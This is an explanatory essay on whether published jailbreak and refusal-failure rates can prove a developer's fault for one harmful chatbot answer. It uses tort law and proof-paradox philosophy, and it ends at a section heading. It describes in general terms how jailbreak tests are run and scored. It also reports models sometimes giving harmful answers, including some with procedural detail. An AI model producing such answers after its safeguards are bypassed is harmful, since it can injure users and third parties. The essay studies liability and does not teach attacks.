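# Whether jailbreak and refusal-failure rates can establish fault for a particular harmful output

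## What a failure rate measures and what a finding of fault requires

Jailbreak rates and refusal-failure rates measure how often an AI language model gives harmful answers that its developer trained it to withhold. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce content it was trained to refuse. A refusal failure is any harmful answer to a request the model should have declined or handled safely, whether or not the user was trying to get past its safeguards. Developers publish these rates when they release a model, and outside testers publish their own.

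People who blame a chatbot's answers for an injury or a death have begun to sue the developers. In October 2026 the legal organization Tech Justice Law filed three suits in San Francisco against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The claims include product liability, negligence and wrongful death (Gibson, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026). The suits allege that OpenAI's negligence led to the death of a 15-year-old and to mental health harms, according to Tech Justice Law's announcement (2026). What the company knew is often in dispute. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A claimant might answer such arguments with the developer's own test results,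 since a company that has measured its model's failures knows that the model fails. That knowledge may or may not amount to fault, meaning blameworthy conduct in the particular case.

Two hypothetical cases illustrate the question. In the recorded case, a person asks a chatbot for something it should decline, receives a harmful answer, acts on it and is hurt. A transcript shows which model gave the answer. In the developer's tests before release, the model answered 5% of such requests harmfully. In the unattributed case, a harmful text from one of several models injures someone, but no log shows which model produced it. Investigators know from earlier incidents that model A produces 80% of such texts, and the injured person sues model A's developer.

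### How testers arrive at a rate

A tester collects a set of harmful requests, sends each one to the model and records the answer. For a jailbreak test, the tester first rewrites the requests in ways meant to defeat the model's training. A judge, which may be a person or another program, marks each answer as harmful or not, and the tester reports the percentage. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put this into notation. A model L, running under particular settings, returns the response L(P) to a prompt P, and the judge J gives the pair a 1 if the attack succeeded and a 0 if it did not. With one attempt at each of n harmful goals, the attack success rate (ASR) is the average of the judge's marks:

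ASR = [J(L(P₁), P₁) + … + J(L(Pₙ), Pₙ)] / n

If 50 of 1,000 requests produce a failure, the failure rate is 5%, but this average does not show how the failures are spread. A model might fail every time on 50 of the requests, or, because it generates its answers partly at random, one time in twenty on all of them. Chouldechova and colleagues found some evidence of this in an experiment with 100 harmful prompts. Over most of the range of randomness settings, increasing the randomness barely changed the average jailbreak success rate but greatly changed the chances of success on individual prompts.

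In September 2026, Anthropic reported on a test of its model Claude Fable 5.1 with harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. When testers reached the model through its programming interface, with no standing instructions, 94.67% of its responses were harmless, which is a failure rate of 5.33%. On the claude.ai website, where the model also receives a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer that include safety guidance), the failure rate was 0.47%, less than a tenth as high. Anthropic deliberately graded strictly, and many of the answers it counted as failures discouraged the dangerous act but went on to give procedural detail. The 5.33% therefore includes answers that differ considerably in seriousness.

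OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports a failure rate close to Anthropic's 5.33%, but for deliberate attacks rather than harmful requests in general. OpenAI used prompts that attacker programs had written to jailbreak its earlier models. GPT-6 Astra refused 94.7% of those concerning moderate violence, so 5.3% got through. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused only 21.6% of the same prompts. Neither the 5.33% nor the 5.3% means that one conversation in twenty ends in a harmful answer, because both companies tested their models without the extra safeguards used in their products. OpenAI also cautions that results on prompts chosen for their difficulty are not representative of ordinary traffic.

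Chouldechova and colleagues separate a test's results from the conclusions people draw from them. The statement that a model failed on 5% of the test prompts, under particular settings and as scored by a particular judge, is a description. The claim that it fails on 5% of such requests from the public is an inference, which can be wrong if the prompts, settings or judge don't represent real use well. Calling the model unsafe based on that inference is an evaluation, and it requires a defensible idea of what safety is. A finding of fault goes further because it is an evaluation of a company's conduct, which attack success rates don't measure.

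### What a claimant has to prove

Most of these disputes belong to tort law, the part of civil law that deals with compensation for injuries. Negligence is the failure to take the care a reasonable person or company would have taken against a foreseeable risk. A claimant cannot prove it in one lump. The philosopher Ross, in *Recent Work on the Proof Paradox*, lists the separate elements: the claimant suffered harm, the defendant caused it, the defendant was negligent, and the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. When the alleged cause is an AI model's answer, four facts are likely to be contested:

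- Which model produced the output.
- What the developer knew of the danger beforehand. Lawyers speak of notice, meaning information that gave a party actual knowledge of a danger, or should have.
- Whether the developer took reasonable care, for example in testing the model, adding safeguards and watching for trouble after release.
- Whether that care would have prevented this output. This is one part of specific causation, the claim that the defendant's conduct caused this injury, as opposed to being able to cause injuries of this kind.

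The claimant must also show that the answer contributed to the injury, on which a failure rate has no bearing at all.

Under strict liability, by contrast, a defendant owes compensation however careful it was. American law applies this rule to some defective products, so the claimant must prove the defect and the injury it caused, but not carelessness. In practice strict liability and negligence overlap, because many American courts decide whether a product's design was defective by asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which is close to the test for negligence. The San Francisco suits plead both theories. A claimant in such a case could use the same failure rate as evidence that the product was defective and that the company was careless, though only carelessness is a matter of fault.

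The standard of proof depends on the kind of case. Gardiner's *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence* gives the usual numerical equivalents. Civil courts require a preponderance of the evidence, which most writers interpret as a probability above 50%. Matters such as libel and contested wills require "clear and convincing evidence", an intermediate standard that corresponds to roughly 65–75%. Criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, commonly put at 90–95%. A criminal court must find both the forbidden act and a blameworthy state of mind, such as intention or recklessness.

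### The proof paradox

If the civil standard is a probability above one half, then any evidence that raises a claim's probability above one half should be enough to prove it. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, uses the term legal probabilism for the view that proving something in law means showing that its probability exceeds a threshold. The main challenge to this view comes from a few imaginary cases.

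In Blue Bus, a bus negligently injures a pedestrian, and nobody knows which company it belonged to. The Blue Bus Company runs 75% of the buses on that route, and there is no other evidence. In Gatecrasher, the organizers of a rodeo count 1,000 people in the seats, but only 300 paid. They sue John, whom a photograph shows at the event. Nobody issued tickets, so he cannot be expected to produce one. Based on these counts, the probability that he did not pay is 70%. Prisoners raises the same problem in criminal law. Of 100 prisoners in a yard, 99 join an attack on a guard and one does not, and no evidence shows which one. For any prisoner the prosecutor picks, the probability of guilt is 99%.

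All three figures exceed the numerical version of the relevant standard, yet many people hesitate to support a verdict against the bus company, John or the prisoner. The odds alone don't explain this hesitation. Gardiner compares evidence that a taxi company operates 75% of the cabs in town with testimony from an eyewitness who identifies the cab's color and is right 70% of the time in tests under similar conditions. Courts are much more willing to find for the claimant on the eyewitness's testimony, although the market share appears to offer the higher probability. The proof paradox is that courts reject bare statistical evidence, which is a group's frequency offered as the only proof of a fact about one member, but accept other evidence that is no more reliable. Philosophers call the favored kind individualized evidence because it seems to concern the particular event, but they disagree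 about what gives it that quality.

Ross points out that the debate over the paradox is mainly about whether statistics can prove a case on their own, and much less about whether a court may admit them as evidence. The problem arises whenever a single element of the claim rests only on a statistic, even if the case includes plenty of ordinary evidence. A real case, the 1945 Massachusetts decision Smith v. Rapid Transit, closely resembles the Blue Bus hypothetical.

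### Where the rate enters in each case

A case where the source model is unidentified has the same structure as the Blue Bus problem. Someone has been injured, the source is one of several candidates, and the only evidence linking the defendant to the injury is its share of the total. Model A's share, at 80%, is slightly higher than the bus company's. If the law requires only a probability above one half, the claimant has proved that model A wrote the text.

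That 80%, however, is a share of harmful texts, which a refusal test does not measure. Suppose model A receives 80,000 requests of the relevant kind and fails on 5% of them, producing 4,000 harmful texts. The other models together receive 10,000 and fail on 10%, producing 1,000. Model A is then the source of 80% of the texts, although its failure rate is half theirs. A court would need to know how much each model was used to calculate the probability that a given model was the source from its failure rate, and the most likely source could as easily be the most popular model as the one with the most careless developer.

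In the recorded case, the transcript already shows which model gave the answer, so the 5% failure rate adds nothing on that point. The 50% threshold applies to the probability that the developer was at fault, given all the evidence, so the claimant doesn't fall far short of it just because the model fails 5% of the time when somebody asks. The rate is relevant only to the remaining questions of knowledge, care and causation.

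A failure rate shows that the developer knew its model sometimes answered such requests harmfully, provided that the test came before the incident and the people who decided on the release saw the result. It does not show that anyone knew about the particular user involved. In the Florida case, OpenAI says it could not have known a particular person's plans.

A failure rate alone does little to establish whether the developer took reasonable care. A court would also want to know how serious the harm was, what else the developer could have done, and what that would have cost. Anthropic's two results suggest that the alternatives and their cost may matter a great deal, since the same model had a lower failure rate when written instructions were added.

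The paradox also arises with causation. Suppose a reasonable safeguard would have cut the failure rate from 5% to 1% without causing any new failures. It would then have prevented (5 − 1) / 5, or 80%, of the failures. The transcript shows what the model answered, but it may not show whether the safeguard would have stopped that particular answer. If the claimant has no other evidence on this point, the recorded case also rests on a bare statistic, though at a later step than the unattributed case.

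There are four main positions on how much a failure rate can prove. Some hold that a rate alone can never establish fault in an individual case, because it describes a group of answers and doesn't show what happened with a particular one. Legal probabilists can reply that a high enough rate is sufficient, since all evidence is fallible and the civil standard requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. Others locate the fault in the decision to release the model, which a court can assess from what the company knew at the time, without working out why one answer went wrong. Still others deny that a known failure rate is fault at all, because every model fails sometimes, and a developer that has taken every precaution a reasonable company would take may still know exactly how often its model fails.

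## The view that a rate alone cannot establish individual fault

People who hold that a failure rate can never establish fault by itself can accept that a model fails on exactly 5% of requests. They object that the figure describes a large group of answers, while a court has to decide about one. American courts have refused on similar grounds to infer what happened in a single case from general odds, and philosophers have tried to explain why such odds are not enough on their own.

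### Two court decisions

The Blue Bus problem comes from a real accident, the subject of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945). At about one in the morning on February 6, 1941, a woman was driving along Main Street in Winthrop when a bus came toward her at about forty miles an hour. She turned to the right to avoid it and hit a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a franchise to run a bus line on Main Street. According to its timetable, a bus left Winthrop Highlands at 12:45 for a half-hour trip that included Main Street. She was driving toward Winthrop Highlands, so a bus running on schedule could have come toward her at about the time of the accident.

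Rapid Transit conceded that if the bus was its own, a jury could decide whether the driver had been negligent. The trial court still directed a verdict for the company, and the Supreme Judicial Court agreed. Private and chartered buses could also use the street, so the ownership of the bus was "a matter of conjecture". At most, the "mathematical chances" perhaps somewhat favored the claim that it was Rapid Transit's, and that was not enough. The court relied on an earlier Massachusetts decision, Sargent v. Massachusetts Accident Co. Under Sargent, the fact that colored cars outnumber black ones among this year's models does not justify a finding that some undescribed car of this year is colored, and the fact that only a minority of men die of cancer does not justify a finding that a particular man did not. A party has proved a claim when the evidence produces "actual belief in its truth"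 in the minds of those deciding, even if they still have some doubts.

In the real case, unlike the textbook version, nobody offered a percentage. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, points out that the evidence was entirely nonstatistical. Thomas (2021), in *De Re Beliefs and Evidence in Legal Cases*, observes that Rapid Transit had no licensed competitor on that street, so the odds may also have been better for the injured driver than in the textbook version. The decision could be read as ruling only that the evidence was thin. But the rule the court took from Sargent also covers statistics, since the examples of cars and cancer deaths are both frequencies. Other American courts have not followed the rule consistently, and Enoch and Fisher (2013), in *Statistical Evidence*, describe the case law as conflicting.

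Under the Sargent rule, the injured person in the unattributed case would probably lose. Model A's 80% share of harmful texts makes it the likely source, but a juror could accept that figure without forming any belief about where this text came from. Another juror might find 80% enough to believe that Model A produced the text, and a test based on what jurors actually believe doesn't explain why they shouldn't.

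In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a statistical challenge to a death sentence. In 1978 a Georgia jury convicted Warren McCleskey, a Black man, of murdering a white police officer during a robbery, and the court sentenced him to death. He argued that race had influenced the sentence, citing a study by David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. Defendants charged with killing white people received the death penalty in 11% of cases, against 1% for those charged with killing Black people. The researchers examined 230 variables other than race that might have explained the gap. In one model that accounted for 39 of them, defendants charged with killing white people were still 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence.

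The trial court had found the study unreliable. The Supreme Court assumed that it was statistically valid but still rejected the claim, five to four. McCleskey had to prove that the people who decided his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose, but he offered no evidence specific to that case. His own expert had testified that such models describe an average effect, and that statistics cannot establish whether race mattered in a given case. The majority thought the study could show only a risk that race had entered some sentencing decisions, and a smaller risk that it had entered any particular one.

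The majority would not infer what had happened at one man's sentencing from figures like Baldus's, even though they could imply that the victim's race had probably made the difference. Baldus thought that race mattered most in cases of middling severity and placed McCleskey's among them. In that range, 34.4% of the cases with white victims ended in a death sentence, against 14.4% of those with Black victims. If nothing but race explained the difference, then (34.4 − 14.4) / 34.4, or 58%, of the death sentences in the white-victim cases depended on the race of the victim. The majority would presumably have responded the same way to a larger disparity. In 2019 Scott Phillips and Justin Marceau followed the cases in the study through to executions and found that the execution rate was 17 times as high in cases with white victims, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years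 After McCleskey v. Kemp*, but that figure is also an average across cases.

McCleskey is weaker support in a suit against an AI developer than it first appears. The U.S. Supreme Court demanded "exceptionally clear proof" because the claim challenged the discretion of prosecutors and juries, whereas a negligence claimant needs only a preponderance of the evidence and does not have to prove a bad purpose. The Court also acknowledged that it had accepted statistics as proof of intent in disputes about hiring and jury selection. An unexplained pattern in an employer's decisions over many years can point to a consistent policy, and the employer has a chance to explain it. Georgia's pattern came from hundreds of juries with different members, and courts do not require jurors to explain their verdicts. A developer is more like the employer, because one company trained the model and chose its safeguards,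 and it can explain the failure rate in court. The expert's concession still applies, however, because an average effect doesn't identify the cases in which it made a difference.

### Causal connection

Thomson works with a version of the bus case that involves taxis. A taxi weaving across the road at night forces Mrs. Smith into a parked car. Six out of ten taxis in town that night belonged to Red Cab and the rest to Green Cab, and she could not see the color. Thomson suspects that what people miss in such a case, and call individualized evidence, is evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute. She distinguishes three kinds of connection:

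- The disputed fact explains the evidence. If a witness thought the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why.
- The evidence explains the disputed fact. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that turned into a drunken brawl, the party would help explain why a Red Cab taxi caused the accident.
- Something else explains both. If a drunk driver crashed a red taxi four blocks farther on a little later, his drunkenness would explain that crash and Mrs. Smith's.

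Like Red Cab's share of the taxis, the Blue Bus Company's share of the buses has none of these connections to the accident, so on this account it cannot support a verdict against the company.

Thomson thinks a just verdict needs a basis that would make it more than luck if the verdict is true. She calls this a guarantee and thinks that causal evidence supplies one, though she grants that an eyewitness may be less reliable than a good statistic. Suppose Bert holds five of the hundred tickets in a lottery, and Alfred, knowing only this, tells him to throw them away because "I know you are going to lose". Bert probably will lose, but Alfred had no business saying that he knew it, even if he turns out to be right. Jurors are in a more serious position than Alfred, because other people will impose a penalty based on what they declare. In a civil case, jurors need only think it more likely than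 not that the facts before them guarantee the defendant's liability.

The law professor Richard Schmalbeck (1986), in *The Trouble with Statistical Evidence*, replied that Red Cab bothers people because the evidence is thin. Suppose Mrs. Smith's lawyer had invited the court to look out of the window, and three of the first five taxis were red. The best estimate would again be 60%, but nobody would trust it. Accident records, drivers' violations and traffic patterns might leave the estimate at 60% while making it much more trustworthy. His point holds for the unattributed case, where an 80% share would deserve far less confidence if it came from four out of five earlier incidents than if it came from 800 out of 1,000. But thin evidence can't be the whole explanation. In another of Thomson's cases, two men independently fire at a third, one with 95 pellets and the other with five, and a single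 pellet kills him. The numbers are exact, yet many people would still hesitate to convict the man who fired 95 of murder.

Gardiner takes a different objection from the philosopher Michael Blome-Tillmann, that statistics sometimes do have a causal connection to an individual's act. Suppose a venue has sold ten seats and 80 people are inside. Oppy, walking past, sees people getting in free and joins them. The large number of gatecrashers helped to cause his gatecrashing, so by the letter of Thomson's account the number is individualized evidence against him. Yet it seems no better a basis for a verdict against Oppy than against anyone else in the crowd. Gardiner suggests that Thomson could reply by requiring that the causal connection itself support the verdict. The crowd influenced Oppy by giving him a motive or cover, but the number counts against him only because it makes any given person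 there likely to be a gatecrasher.

Thomson's notion of a guarantee is harder to repair. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Thomson, ‘Liability and Individualized Evidence’*, a handout for a 2012 philosophy of law course, raises the worry that luck and guarantees may themselves be matters of probability, in which case her account leaves the puzzle unsolved. The handout also includes the case of a company that owns every taxi in town. Its 100% share is still a market share, but it would surely settle who was responsible. Thomson's article provides the basis for an answer, since she allows that evidence of what the culprit was like becomes evidence against a particular person once he is the only candidate who fits. But that answer treats a 99.9% share very differently from a 100% share, which not everyone will find plausible.

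In the unattributed case, model A's 80% share did not cause this text to appear, and model A writing the text would not explain the share. A phrase that only model A uses would be different, because model A's authorship would explain why the phrase is there. A fault that disabled model A's filters that day would also be different, because it could have caused the text to appear.

### Sensitivity and incentives

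Enoch and Fisher, two law professors who developed their theory partly with the philosopher Levi Spectre, compare a 70% reliable eyewitness who says a Blue Bus caused an accident with evidence that the Blue Bus company owns 70% of the buses. The odds are the same, but people prefer the witness, and Enoch and Fisher argue that this is because of sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. If another company's bus had caused the accident, the witness would probably not have identified it as a Blue Bus. But the company would still have owned 70% of the buses, and a court relying on that figure would still have found against it.

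The main difficulty is that much ordinary evidence is insensitive too. Gardiner gives the example of a suspect whose fingerprints are at the scene because he knew the victim. Fingerprints are a standard kind of individualized evidence, but these would be there whether or not he was guilty. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher answer that sensitivity is a mark of good individualized evidence, while even the best statistical evidence lacks it.

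A court's job is to decide cases accurately and to influence conduct, and they argue that sensitivity matters for its effect on conduct, not for its own sake. If a person will face the same evidence whatever he does, the law gives him little reason to behave well. Suppose hundreds of people have entered a rodeo without paying, and the headcount alone is enough to make anyone in the crowd liable. Someone in the crowd then gains nothing by having bought a ticket. Gardiner thinks this argument applies to very few cases. Most accidents and crimes would not have happened if the person responsible had behaved differently, so a bus driver who avoids a collision also avoids the lawsuit. And the smaller bus company still has reason to prevent accidents, because somebody may witness them.

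The incentive argument is stronger in the unattributed case than in Blue Bus. In the worked example from the previous section, model A produced 4,000 harmful texts and the other models together produced 1,000. Suppose none can be traced and each injures someone. If courts always held the most likely source liable, model A's developer would pay for all 5,000 injuries and its competitors for none. Yet model A's failure rate was half theirs, so its developer would be paying for the failures of worse models. Schmalbeck noticed the same problem with Red Cab, which would pay for all the accidents though it had caused perhaps 60% of them. He preferred to divide liability by market share, as a California court did in a case about a drug with many manufacturers.

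Gardiner's objection still has some force here, because Model A's developer would save money with every failure it prevented, each one being a potential lawsuit. But it would keep paying for harm caused by its competitors' models until its own model produced fewer than 1,000 harmful texts, which would mean cutting its failure rate from 5% to below 1.25%. Its competitors would have less reason to keep logs that could identify their own models. In the unattributed case, the 80% figure clearly fails the sensitivity test, since it would be the same whichever model had written the text, and the effect on incentives gives a court a practical reason to care about sensitivity.

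### Errors that call for an explanation

In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, the philosopher Martin Smith bases his account on what is normal, which he distinguishes from what is statistically frequent. Evidence gives a claim "normic support" when the claim would normally be true given that evidence, so that its being false would need an explanation. If an eyewitness identifies a Blue Bus and the bus turns out to belong to someone else, there must be an explanation, such as bad light or a lie. If the only evidence is that the Blue Bus Company runs 75% of the buses, and the bus turns out to be one of the other 25%, no explanation is needed. Market share therefore gives no normic support to a verdict against the company, however large the share is.

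Smith makes this precise by ranking possible worlds, or ways things might have been, from more to less normal. Evidence supports a claim if the claim is true in all the most normal worlds in which the evidence exists. Gardiner objects that irrelevant facts then support anything that is normally true. Grass is normally green, so the fact that polar bears have elongated hind paws would count as evidence that grass is green. She suggests that a defender could drop the possible worlds and keep the basic idea that some errors call for an explanation and others do not. This leaves "normal" undefined, so the account then depends on people agreeing about what is normal in the field concerned.

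There is enough agreement to address cases where no record shows which model wrote a harmful text. If a log wrongly listed model A as the author, an engineer would look for a cause, such as a mislabeled server or an altered record. But if all anyone knows is that model A writes 80% of such texts, and another model turns out to have written this one, no investigation is necessary, because other models write one in five.

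### Knowledge, relevant alternatives and random picking

The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that legal proof requires knowledge. Jurors in a criminal trial must know that the defendant is guilty, while jurors in a civil trial need only know that the defendant is probably liable. On her account, even a belief about probabilities counts as knowledge only if the evidence rules out the relevant alternatives. Bare statistics always leave open one relevant alternative, that this case is an exception to the general pattern. Jurors who hear only that the Blue Bus Company runs 75% of the buses therefore don't know that it was probably responsible.

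Gardiner gives a related account in *The Reasonable and the Relevant* (2019), but does not make knowledge the test. She argues that a party proves a claim when the evidence rules out the relevant ways it could be false. Which possibilities are relevant depends on the standard of proof, so a civil court can ignore remote possibilities that a criminal court must consider. In Blue Bus, the possibility that another company owned the bus is not remote, and the market share does not rule it out. Testimony from an imperfect witness does address that possibility, and the court can then disregard the chance that the witness was mistaken unless there is reason to take it seriously.

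Thomas objects that Moss's standard leaves it unclear what counts as a reasonable doubt, doesn't explain borderline cases and gives little useful guidance. The same objection applies to "relevant", because applying the standard largely depends on deciding which alternatives are relevant. Defenders can fairly reply that courts already make such decisions whenever they ask whether a doubt is reasonable, and that a numerical threshold only hides the difficulty. The decision is easy in the unattributed case, at least, because the other models are known sources of such texts. Each is therefore a relevant alternative, and a share of 80% doesn't rule any of them out.

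A more recent proposal returns to the idea that individualized evidence is about the defendant and statistical evidence is not. *Statistical Evidence is Random Picking Evidence* argues that random picking distinguishes the two, and that the standard examples obscure this to different degrees. Random picking is easiest to see in Prisoners, where the prosecutor can pick any of the hundred men and the evidence against him will be exactly the same. It is less obvious in Blue Bus, because the claimant has a reason to choose the biggest company, but the calculation still treats the bus in the accident as a random draw from all the buses on the route. In the same way, the 80% figure treats the text that caused the injury as a random draw from all the harmful texts that anyone has traced. Thomas reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, arguing that a verdict requires a justified belief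 about this particular defendant, which bare statistics cannot provide.

These theories give different reasons why market share is not enough, and they extend fairly easily to the unattributed case. If any of them is right, the person who sues model A's developer needs more than the 80% figure.

### Care and causation in the recorded case

In the recorded case, nobody needs a statistic to identify the source of the answer. Using the failure rate to prove what the developer knew does not raise the paradox either, because no one is drawing a conclusion about one answer from a group of answers. A test report that the developer's managers had read is evidence of their knowledge in the same way as a memo or an email. The remaining disputes are whether the developer took reasonable care and whether such care would have prevented this answer.

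Thomson's account is more favorable to a claimant trying to prove a lack of care than its verdict on Blue Bus would suggest, because it does not exclude all statistics. Suppose a man claims that an organization refused him a job because of his race, and he shows that the racial makeup of its workforce differs widely from that of the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both the makeup of the workforce and the refusal, so Thomson counts the figures as individualized evidence. A failure rate can work the same way. If gaps in a model's safety training explain both its failures in testing and its harmful answer to the user, the rate is causally connected to the incident through a weakness in the model. But the rate is evidence of negligence only if carelessness produced that weakness, and a developer that took every reasonable precaution might still have a model with the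 same weakness and the same rate. The claimant would need a further fact, for example that the developer had dropped a planned round of testing to release the model sooner.

Sensitivity raises the empirical question of whether the rate would have been lower if the developer had been careful. If careful developers usually achieve 1% on the same test, a rate of 5% would distinguish this developer from them, and a belief in its negligence might be sensitive. If careful developers also get about 5%, we would hold the same belief whether or not it was true. The comparison would have to hold test conditions fixed, because Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1 differed by more than a factor of ten depending on whether the model had a system prompt.

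Normic support also requires a comparison. It depends on whether something must have gone wrong at the company if a model fails on 5% of such requests. A rate that would be alarming for one kind of request may be ordinary for another, especially when the testers chose their prompts because earlier models had failed on them. On the knowledge and relevant-alternatives accounts, the claimant must rule out the possibility that the developer took reasonable care and the model failed anyway. That possibility is relevant because every model fails sometimes, and the failure rate alone does not exclude it.

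The theories explain how evidence has to be related to a fact, but whether a developer took reasonable care is a judgment that weighs the harm against the burden of preventing it, not simply a fact that a witness could have seen. A court therefore can't use any of the theories to decide whether releasing a model with a 5% failure rate was reasonable. They do support the narrower conclusion that the rate can't establish negligence without evidence about what a careful developer would have done.

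The theories matter again when the question is causation. Suppose the claimant has shown, from internal documents, that the developer carelessly left out a safeguard that would have cut the failure rate from 5% to 1%. The safeguard would have stopped four failures in five, and the remaining question is whether it would have stopped this one. Giving this answer an 80% chance treats it as a random draw from the model's failures. On the sensitivity account, the 80% figure cannot settle the question, because it would be the same if the safeguard would have missed this answer. Such a miss would also need no explanation, and it remains a relevant possibility that the figure does not address. Thomson would want to find some feature of this answer that the safeguard's absence would explain. On each theory, therefore, the claimant should lose on this point without more evidence, such as the result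 of replaying the prompt with the safeguard in place.

Courts in some other cases demand less. Sridharan (2025), in *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts*, discusses lawsuits over substances that raise the risk of a disease without any immediate effect. The claimant must prove both specific causation and general causation, meaning that the substance can cause the disease. In Merrell Dow v. Havner, the Texas Supreme Court reasoned from an example in which six out of 1,000 people develop a condition without taking a drug. If nine out of 1,000 people who take the drug develop it, the drug accounts for only three of the nine, and any given patient's condition is more likely to have another cause. If more than twelve develop it, the drug becomes the more likely cause. The court recognized that this reasoning was controversial but found a rational basis for connecting a doubling of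 risk with the civil standard of proof. In the recorded case, leaving out the safeguard made a failure five times as likely.

A claimant in a toxic tort case generally also needs an expert to rule out other plausible causes of the illness, such as heavy smoking in someone who worked with asbestos. Sridharan argues that this testimony still isn't individualized evidence, because it only makes the alternatives less likely and does not trace the illness to the defendant's product. If he is right, courts accept a kind of proof that fails the requirements of the causal, sensitivity and normic accounts. He tentatively offers a legal explanation, classing the expert's testimony as direct evidence of causation and a market share as indirect evidence, from which jurors have to draw the conclusion themselves. He connects this distinction with fairness to the defendant, who can challenge an expert in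 court but has no proper chance to rebut what jurors work out on their own.

Someone who believes that a rate can never be enough must therefore either hold that courts decide these toxic tort cases wrongly or accept that a rate can prove specific causation once an expert has excluded the plausible alternatives. The second option seems more reasonable, and it is a smaller concession than it appears, because the claimant would still have to prove the developer's carelessness from other evidence. The first option would leave injured people without compensation whenever a statistic is the best evidence available, which Ross argues in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps* can itself be a serious injustice.

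## The view that a high enough rate can be sufficient

Legal probabilists hold that a civil claim is proved when the evidence makes it more likely than not, whether that evidence is testimony or statistics. The idea goes back to the early eighteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), though it remains a minority view among legal scholars. Most probabilists use "probability" to mean the degree of belief that the evidence supports, which may differ from the frequency in a test report. A court should therefore believe the claim less strongly if it finds that an 80% figure is unrepresentative or based on too little data. But if the court still thinks the claim is probably true after that correction, a probabilist sees no further reason to withhold a verdict.

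The main argument for this view is accuracy. Suppose 1,000 people bring claims like the one in the unattributed case, and model A wrote 80% of the texts. A court that always finds against model A's developer will be wrong 200 times, and a court that always finds for it will be wrong 800 times. Always finding for the developer is better only if making the wrong company pay is more than four times as bad as leaving an injured person with nothing. Ross points out that the civil standard suggests the two errors are about equally bad. Criminal courts require much stronger proof because a false conviction is much worse than a false acquittal.

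Krauss, in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that nobody has justified giving up this accuracy. He is willing to grant that bare statistics lack a causal connection to the event, or fall short of knowledge, but he asks why a court should care. Moss, for example, holds that civil jurors must know that the defendant is probably liable, but the model jury instructions Krauss quotes from four federal circuits require only that the claim be more likely true than not. Opponents can cite Smith v. Rapid Transit, where the Massachusetts court required actual belief, so existing law supports both sides.

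Probabilists can also question the imaginary cases. Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, argues that Gatecrasher and Prisoners misdescribe how courts work, because a claimant has to allege a particular wrongful act and then prove that the defendant committed it. If the rodeo organizers pick out one of the fraudulent entries, the chance that John made that entry is one in 1,000. This argument seems to overlook that John presumably entered only once, so the organizers could specify his entry and ask whether he paid. Schauer also accepts that his argument doesn't apply to Blue Bus, where the act is specific and only the defendant's identity is in doubt. The unattributed case is like Blue Bus in this respect, so a probabilist still has to defend the verdict against model A's developer.

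### When no individualized evidence can exist

Ross begins his defense of statistical evidence with the claimants who lose when courts reject it. In what he calls an epistemic gap, someone has wrongfully suffered harm and the court can identify a group that includes whoever caused it, but the claimant cannot possibly find the kind of evidence that would single that party out. If bare statistics are never enough, every claimant in this position loses, however badly the defendants behaved.

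His industrial example is mesothelioma, an often fatal disease caused by asbestos. Many workers who developed it had worked for several employers, each of which had negligently exposed them to asbestos dust. According to a medical theory popular at the time, a single fiber could cause the disease, so one employer was responsible, but nobody could tell which. Under the usual test, a worker had to show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's negligence, and no worker could show this against any employer. Beginning with Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services in 2002, British courts made an exception where a negligent employer had materially increased the risk. A worker could recover the full amount from one such employer, which could then seek contributions from the others in proportion to the risk each had created. Lord Bingham accepted that this might be unjust to an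 employer, but he thought the injustice "heavily outweighed by the injustice of denying redress to a victim".

Ross thinks the result was right because it brought the workers closer to the position they would have been in without the wrong, moved money from large companies to sick laborers, and gave employers a reason to be careful. Some employers had not even provided showers for workers caked in asbestos dust, and they would have had no legal reason to install any if no one could ever prove causation. Enoch and Fisher's argument about incentives, which counts against relying on statistics in Gatecrasher, supports relying on them here.

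An opponent can reply that the statistics mattered less in these cases than Ross suggests, because every employer had already been negligent and the courts used the figures only to decide which of them had to pay. Lawyers also disagree about whether the courts accepted a statistic as proof of causation or changed the law so that a claimant no longer had to prove causation in the ordinary sense. If the courts changed the law, the asbestos cases don't show that a bare statistic can prove anything. Ross acknowledges the disagreement and says his moral argument doesn't depend on which interpretation is right.

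He also admits that Blue Bus is a harder case, because only one company was negligent and a verdict based on market share might hold the other liable. He offers two reasons for dividing liability by market share anyway. First, if the companies have similar safety standards, their shares roughly reflect the risk each imposes on pedestrians, and a company with better standards can present evidence of them. Second, bus companies could cheaply fit their vehicles with trackers, so they bear some responsibility for the missing evidence.

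The point about trackers applies well to AI. A developer that runs its own model can usually keep a log far more easily than an injured stranger can reconstruct one, although it can't log the use of a model that other people download and run. The point about similar standards applies less well, because AI models can differ greatly in how often they fail. In the example from the first section, model A failed on 5% of requests and its competitors on 10%.

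### Market-share liability

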